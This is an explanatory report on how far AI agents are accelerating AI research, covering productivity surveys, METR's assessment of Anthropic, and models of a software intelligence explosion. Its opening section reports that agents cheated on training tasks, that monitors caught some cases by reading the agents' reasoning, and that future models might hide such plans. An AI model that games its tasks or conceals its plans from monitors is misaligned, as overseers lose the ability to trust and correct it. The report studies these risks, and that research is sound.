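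Monitors can do some of this reading. In the August study, monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, partly because Claude tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning. One agent remarked that rerunning the same model was "just a lottery". Anthropic cautions that future models might not mention such plans as openly.

People could still follow the methods from the April experiment, and Wen and colleagues understood them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect agents' methods to become harder to follow if agents learn only from whether those methods score well, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can understand.

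Even a clear account of how a model was trained would not reveal everything it had learned. A trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless, and an agent that selects the data could unintentionally pass on its own flaws. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Its April and August experiments could not measure this because the newly trained models did not go on to train others.

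## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

The experiments with agents that train other models covered single projects, so they don't show how much faster a whole laboratory now improves its models. The figures that laboratories publish on this question often measure different things, and people easily confuse four quantities:

- AI activity is how much the agents run, in hours, tokens or dollars.
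- Output per person is how much useful work each researcher gets done in a day.
- Speed of research is how quickly the laboratory finds and confirms better methods.
- The rate of progress in capability is how fast the models get better, which also depends on how much compute goes into training them.

Suppose a laboratory's agents increase their work from 10 to 100 hours a day per researcher, and each researcher can now prepare three times as many experiments. The laboratory's chips were already busy 90 percent of the time, so it can run only 11 percent more experiments. If better methods account for half of the progress in capability and bigger training runs for the other half, the tenfold increase in agents' work speeds up progress by less than 6 percent.

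### Agent hours and dollars

Agent activity at OpenAI has risen very fast. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours per person per day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, at the prices outside customers pay, and $2,400 a day in October, according to OpenAI's November report. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits the monthly doubling in recent usage that Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

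These figures don't measure results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. An agent that spends three hours on a failed repair still adds three hours to the total. If a researcher sets four agents on the same problem and keeps only the best answer, the total includes the running time of all four.

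### What researchers think of their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Others doubt it more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the median answer in February, with an earlier model, was only two, and that the heaviest AI users were more likely to respond. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times.

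The main reason to distrust self-reported speedups is a trial from early 2025. METR (2025) randomly assigned whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold, though this is only an illustration because the people and tools were different.

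METR's follow-up with 57 developers no longer found a slowdown. Developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to the AI Futures Project's summary. METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If a developer has four one-hour tasks, and AI cuts one of them to 15 minutes and makes no difference to the others, the developer is 1.23 times as fast overall, but a trial that leaves out that task will find no effect.

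In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

### From lines of code to speed of research

Another way to estimate output per person is to start from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, output per person then rises by

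8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes if other work is a somewhat tighter bottleneck than the model assumes, because coding must then have sped up by much more than eightfold to produce so much code, and the time saved goes into the other work. The calculation fails only if the other work is a strict bottleneck.

The bigger problem is deciding what counts as code. Developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as the middle value, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets a gain in output of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a web page that displays the progress of a project people could already keep track of. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

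Research speeds up by less than that, because ideas still need chips to test them. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of research = (output per person)^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold gain. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the pace of research, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain in output. The exponents behind these estimates are guesses, and nobody has measured how well extra people substitute for extra chips at a frontier laboratory.

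### Experiments per researcher

The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research speed. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which lets researchers run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI published newer counts in November. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads them as almost flat, although agent use had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also climbed steeply. This is one commentator's reading of a chart, and it is consistent with the September record, since the counts could have peaked and then levelled off. If it is right, OpenAI looks rather like the laboratory in the opening example, which had plenty of agents but no spare chips.

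Research could also speed up while the number of experiments stays flat. The same 1,000 chip-days can run 100 small experiments or 10 large ones, and a researcher whose agents rule out bad ideas beforehand may need fewer. Security measures can also affect the number. After OpenAI shut down a training service in July, reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

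The most important thing to measure is progress in capability, which requires a scale that can still register improvement after models reach 100 percent on a test. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so that capable models do well on hard benchmarks. This lets analysts compare models that took different tests. OpenAI tracks its own version as one of its measures of research output. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

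Outsiders seldom see the work behind such scores. In October, TIME covered a report on how AI companies are trying to build self-improving AI (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*). Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct evidence so far on how fast one of these companies is moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on internal data and about 15 interviews. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not use the models themselves.

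Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimates from the index vary just as widely:

| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
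| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the second row comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 1.4 could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

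METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

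Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can check the weaker part of the case, the argument from the index, but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In August the company said publicly that it was still below a factor of two, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

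### How a tenfold gain can become a doubling

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even a gain of that size could be compatible with only a doubling of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If bigger training runs and better algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. And if people and chips matter equally in finding better algorithms, making research three times as fast with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times the output per person. The same assumptions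 turn the estimates above into the following figures:

| Gain in output per person | Speed of research | Progress in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 (survey, March 2026) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 (Slack polls, October 2026) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra thinks today's gain must be around tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. The striking match with the Slack polls is weak evidence, because METR's twofold estimate is uncertain and squaring it magnifies any error.

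### Other explanations for the faster trend

Fitting a straight line can make a single jump look like lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show one big step, at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. If so, AI could still be helping a lot, but less than the headline figure suggests.

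The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

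This could explain the late-2025 break, which METR also suspects had causes other than AI. It is less clear whether this explains why progress was still fast a year later. METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued fast progress are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether those reasons resolve the objection. Further data would help, because a one-time gain from a new training method should give a steady new pace, whereas growing help from AI should make the pace rise again unless the difficulty of finding new ideas grows just as fast.

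There is a similar problem with OpenAI's data. In late November, METR examined data showing that the company's pretraining error had recently begun falling faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and had unused computing power to exploit. If so, the sudden improvement would mostly reflect delayed progress. gw does not claim to have proved this, but wants it treated as the default explanation until there is a better one.

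### A measurement that would settle it

The missing evidence is a comparison in which only the AI differs. A laboratory could give similar research teams the same number of chips and randomly assign each team either current agents or agents from a year earlier. After three months, it would train models with each team's best recipe and measure how much compute they need to reach a fixed score on tests that no team has seen. If the teams with old agents cut the compute by 10 percent and those with new agents cut it by 20 percent, research with the new agents was slightly more than twice as fast, because two successive cuts of 10 percent save only 19 percent.

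A laboratory could measure how much AI speeds up its development work without relying on self-report or lines of code. It would need to hold computing power and hiring constant and prevent researchers from choosing which tasks to give to AI agents. It could then combine the result with the growth of its training compute to work out AI's share of progress in capability.

Comparing teams that use new agents with teams that use old ones would be expensive, and a laboratory has too few teams to average out the luck of who finds a good idea. Ideas would also spread between the groups, which would make the new agents look less useful than they are. The teams assigned old agents might refuse to work with them, much as developers in METR's study refused the study's conditions for some of their tasks. A laboratory could try the comparison first on post-training, where runs take days and many small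 teams could take part, though AI may help more there than in pretraining.

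## Which loops could sustain accelerating progress

AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but that pace could level off, fall back or keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration only in the last case, when AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in staff or chips. Software is the most discussed candidate because it can improve without waiting for a factory. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The argument needs four premises:

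1. AI can take over nearly all research labor.
2. Each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.
3. Research can keep speeding up without more chips for experiments.
4. Software is still far from its limits.

If one of them fails, AI could still make research much faster, but the pace would stop rising.

### The work that AI can't do

Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work on every project, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people did. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then speeds up by a factor of

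1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

With s = 10, the overall speedup is 5.3, and with s = 100 it is 9.2. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10.

This assumes that a project always needs the same human work, but a laboratory can often get by with less. If people take too long to pick the ten most promising experiments, agents can run a hundred and keep whatever works. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for such trade-offs. Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let σ measure how easily other work can make up for them, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Unlimited AI labor could then multiply research output by at most

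(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people still do a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is tenfold when σ is 0, a hundredfold when it is 0.5, and about 370-fold when it is 0.61. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, so it may not apply to AI laboratories.

AI research could also accelerate without ever becoming fully automated, if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and by Tadepalli's estimate each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this trend that came from bigger training runs, Tadepalli finds that the ceiling on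 research output doubles 3.45 times for every doubling of research effort. Acceleration requires more than one doubling. This condition probably holds but could fail, since the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2.

The method assumes that the tasks left to people are the long ones. But AI might still be bad at some short tasks, such as deciding whether a training recipe is worth scaling up, which might take an experienced researcher only ten minutes. If people keep making decisions like this, their share of the work could stop shrinking even as AI time horizons keep growing.

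### When research pays for itself

Improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so the supply of AI researchers has to grow fast enough to make up for it. A simple research equation shows how fast that is:

growth rate of S = c × Lᵖ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of software, L is research labor and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L then grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

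growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − β)

Progress accelerates if p is greater than β, or equivalently if r = p/β is greater than 1. The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can estimate r from historical data without knowing p or β. If labor and software both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labor.

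Each doubling of S multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Suppose that twice the labor makes research twice as fast, so p = 1, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
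| Fifth | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |

In practice p is probably well below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and need chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 0.3. With p at 0.3, the fifth doubling takes 5.2 months at r = 1.2 and 8.6 months at r = 0.7. Whether progress speeds up still depends on r, but the change is much more gradual.

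### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, published by Forethought, is 1.2. They started with an estimate based on computer vision data and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
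| Post-training and scaffolds bring further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

They then allowed for a threefold error in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a roughly 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

Several steps are guesses, and the first adjustment matters most. It doubles r because a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Without this adjustment, the final r would be about 0.6, well below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden also made an estimate that counts only lower running costs, not gains in capability. That estimate was between 1 and 2, but it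 leaves out the last three corrections in the table, all of which lower r.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) look at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and stress that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models, alongside an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

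Tadepalli's own figure is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It compares a 2.51-fold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.36-fold yearly growth in research staff:

ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Here efficiency means how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it already handles. Acceleration needs both efficiency and the shrinking human share, because more efficient AI researchers don't help with tasks they can't do, and AI that can do every task doesn't help much if a laboratory has enough computing power to run only a few copies. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 percent, only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

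The estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gain depended on larger budgets, and only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of them. If only that part continued on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, since researchers could look for methods that suit the hardware they have. Still, a trend from years of growing budgets may be a poor guide to years without growth.

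### Chips for experiments

A million AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labor rises a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stay the same, and the two inputs start with equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research output |
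|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and extra labor can raise output only up to a limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labor would only double output in this example. If the elasticity is 1 or more, extra labor can raise output without limit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that compute can easily replace labor.

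Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest AI model, experiments grow as the models do. Experiments of that size became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. The estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the estimate is right, software could accelerate on fixed hardware only if improvements got easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

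The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted 90 percent of its research and development computing to experiments in 2024 and 10 percent to final training runs.

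People who expect acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, catch bugs before a run starts and learn more from small models. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to work only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. The two also point out that bigger budgets have not allowed more experiments at the scale of the largest models, because those models grew too. If those are the experiments that matter, a fixed supply of chips would slow progress less than it seems.

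These replies make a large initial speed-up plausible, but they don't show that it could continue indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, with labor and chips equally important. If AI replaced every researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, research labor would rise 900-fold. Their formula turns this into a 15-fold speed-up:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

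The first factor is smaller because parallel workers duplicate effort. The final estimate, made after comparing this result with surveys and other methods, has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. No laboratory has increased its labor 900-fold while keeping the same chips, so all these figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a chip that is running an agent can't be used for an experiment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

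### Retraining new models

Forethought's earlier estimate assumes r = 2.5, in which case the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of software efficiency without retraining and six with it. At r = 1.2, it doubles after about 20 doublings without retraining and 21 with it.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated retraining directly and found that it made practically no difference. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. One reason is that a laboratory can use longer training runs again once progress slows, which reduces the slowdown.

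### How much room is left

Forethought estimated in March 2025 that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, before reaching its limits. One of the estimate's two parts compares AI training with human learning. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first AI that matches top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, training could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, which accounts for five of the 12 orders of magnitude.

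The other seven orders of magnitude would come from surpassing the brain. A person spends only part of each day on relevant learning and dies after seeing far less data than a brain could probably use. The brain also sends signals through slow nerve fibers, and its design had to fit into the human genome. Davidson and Houlden later put the total at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The largest gain they found in the historical data was two orders of magnitude in three years.

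The figures for surpassing the brain are guesses. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said they came mostly from asking people how large various improvements might be, and agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable. A wider range makes it more likely that progress quickly fizzles out, and also more likely that there is a very dramatic explosion.

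Room for improvement does not guarantee acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If efficiency could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, progress would accelerate over the first two and slow over the remaining ten. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner or much later than this.

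Overall, they forecast a roughly 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. The forecast does not depend entirely on progress continuing to accelerate. They assume that software accounts for half of normal progress, so an initial eightfold speed-up in software that held steady would already bring four years of progress in one.

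### Why chips may sustain acceleration better than software

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares Forethought's three feedback loops. The table adds Forethought's estimates of how far each loop could go.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance of sustaining acceleration by itself | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 | 50% | 12 |
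| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 5 |

The software figure is 50 percent here, slightly lower than in Davidson and Houlden's later paper.

Chip technology looks better because research on chips has been so productive. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Davidson and colleagues lowered this to three to count only the thinking that AI could do, then doubled it to six because more computing also allows better models. They reduced that to four because the easiest gains have already been made, and made a further allowance for experts' warnings that current chip technology is near its limits.

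Because its returns are so high, chip technology could accelerate for longer than software despite having less room to improve. If its r also fell linearly, from 4 to zero over six orders of magnitude, it would stay above 1 for four and a half of them, compared with two for software. But only about two of the six are available with the current kind of chip. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase information.

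The argument is simpler for chip production. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Forethought estimates that production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more using all the sun's energy.

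The loops also reinforce one another. In the model that Davidson and colleagues use, the loops' r values add up, so software with an r of 0.7 and chip technology with an r of 0.6 would accelerate together, though neither could alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75 percent chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and a 90 percent chance for all three loops. The loops could also fail together, for example if extra intelligence turns out to be of little use in research.

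These probabilities are conditional on AI and robots doing all the work in the loop, and they exclude regulation and other human decisions to slow down. The 80 percent for chip production therefore applies only if robots take over chip-making, which is much further off than automated software research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two camps. One expects an explosion in software within 3 to 12 months, once AI can do the research. The other, which includes more economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

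A weaker version of the hardware loop already exists. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, though people still build the factories. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors rather than customers fund most of these companies' spending, so the loop currently depends on investors' confidence as much as on revenue.

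### What would stop each route first

Nobody has measured r for any single route, so the table below covers only the other three premises. Its entries are rough judgments, and the hardware route has two rows because kernels and chips face different limits.

| Route | Work left to people | Cost of testing a change | Room | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Review, choice of experiments | Low | Small once the waste is gone | Human work |
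| Training data and grading | Judging what no program can check | Medium | Large | Human judgment |
| Architectures and learning algorithms | Choosing what to scale up | High | Large | Chips for experiments |
| Scaffolds and tools | Little | Low | Set by the model's weights | Room |
| Hardware: kernels | Little | Low | Often a factor of two or less | Room |
| Hardware: chips and factories | Verification, physical work | Very high | Large | Physical work |
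| Direct training of successors | Goals, final approval | High at full scale | Large | Human judgment |

Agents already write most training code, so speeding them up adds little while people still review the code and decide which experiments to run. If those steps were removed, the next limit would be that making training code more efficient saves computing power only until the waste is gone. After that, the code helps mainly by making other research easier.

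The data route could keep going for some time in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. In other fields, how far it can go depends on the quality of the grader. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of web text gives a one-time gain, and that practice environments are easier to keep supplying and better suited to automation.

Architectures and learning algorithms are the best candidates for large software gains, but they depend most on premise 3. Testing a design takes much longer than inventing one, so better predictions from small experiments would help more than additional ideas.

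Scaffolds and kernels have the fastest loops but probably the lowest ceilings. Both can still help other routes get past their limits. A kernel that is twice as fast lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and a better scaffold lets agents take over work that people still do.

Only making more and better chips can repeatedly raise the supply of computing power. This loop would first have to overcome slow verification and the factory work that robots can't yet do. Burtsev shows how a shortage of computing power could hold back even successful software. In one scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. The shortage begins before superintelligence if data centers have only twice what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, but it never begins if they have eight times as much.

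An agent that trains its own successor can use every other route, so it is also subject to their limits. Its reliance on human judgment about goals and quality would probably limit it before a shortage of chips did. If a laboratory let the agent make those judgments too, the next limit would be the cost of testing at full scale.
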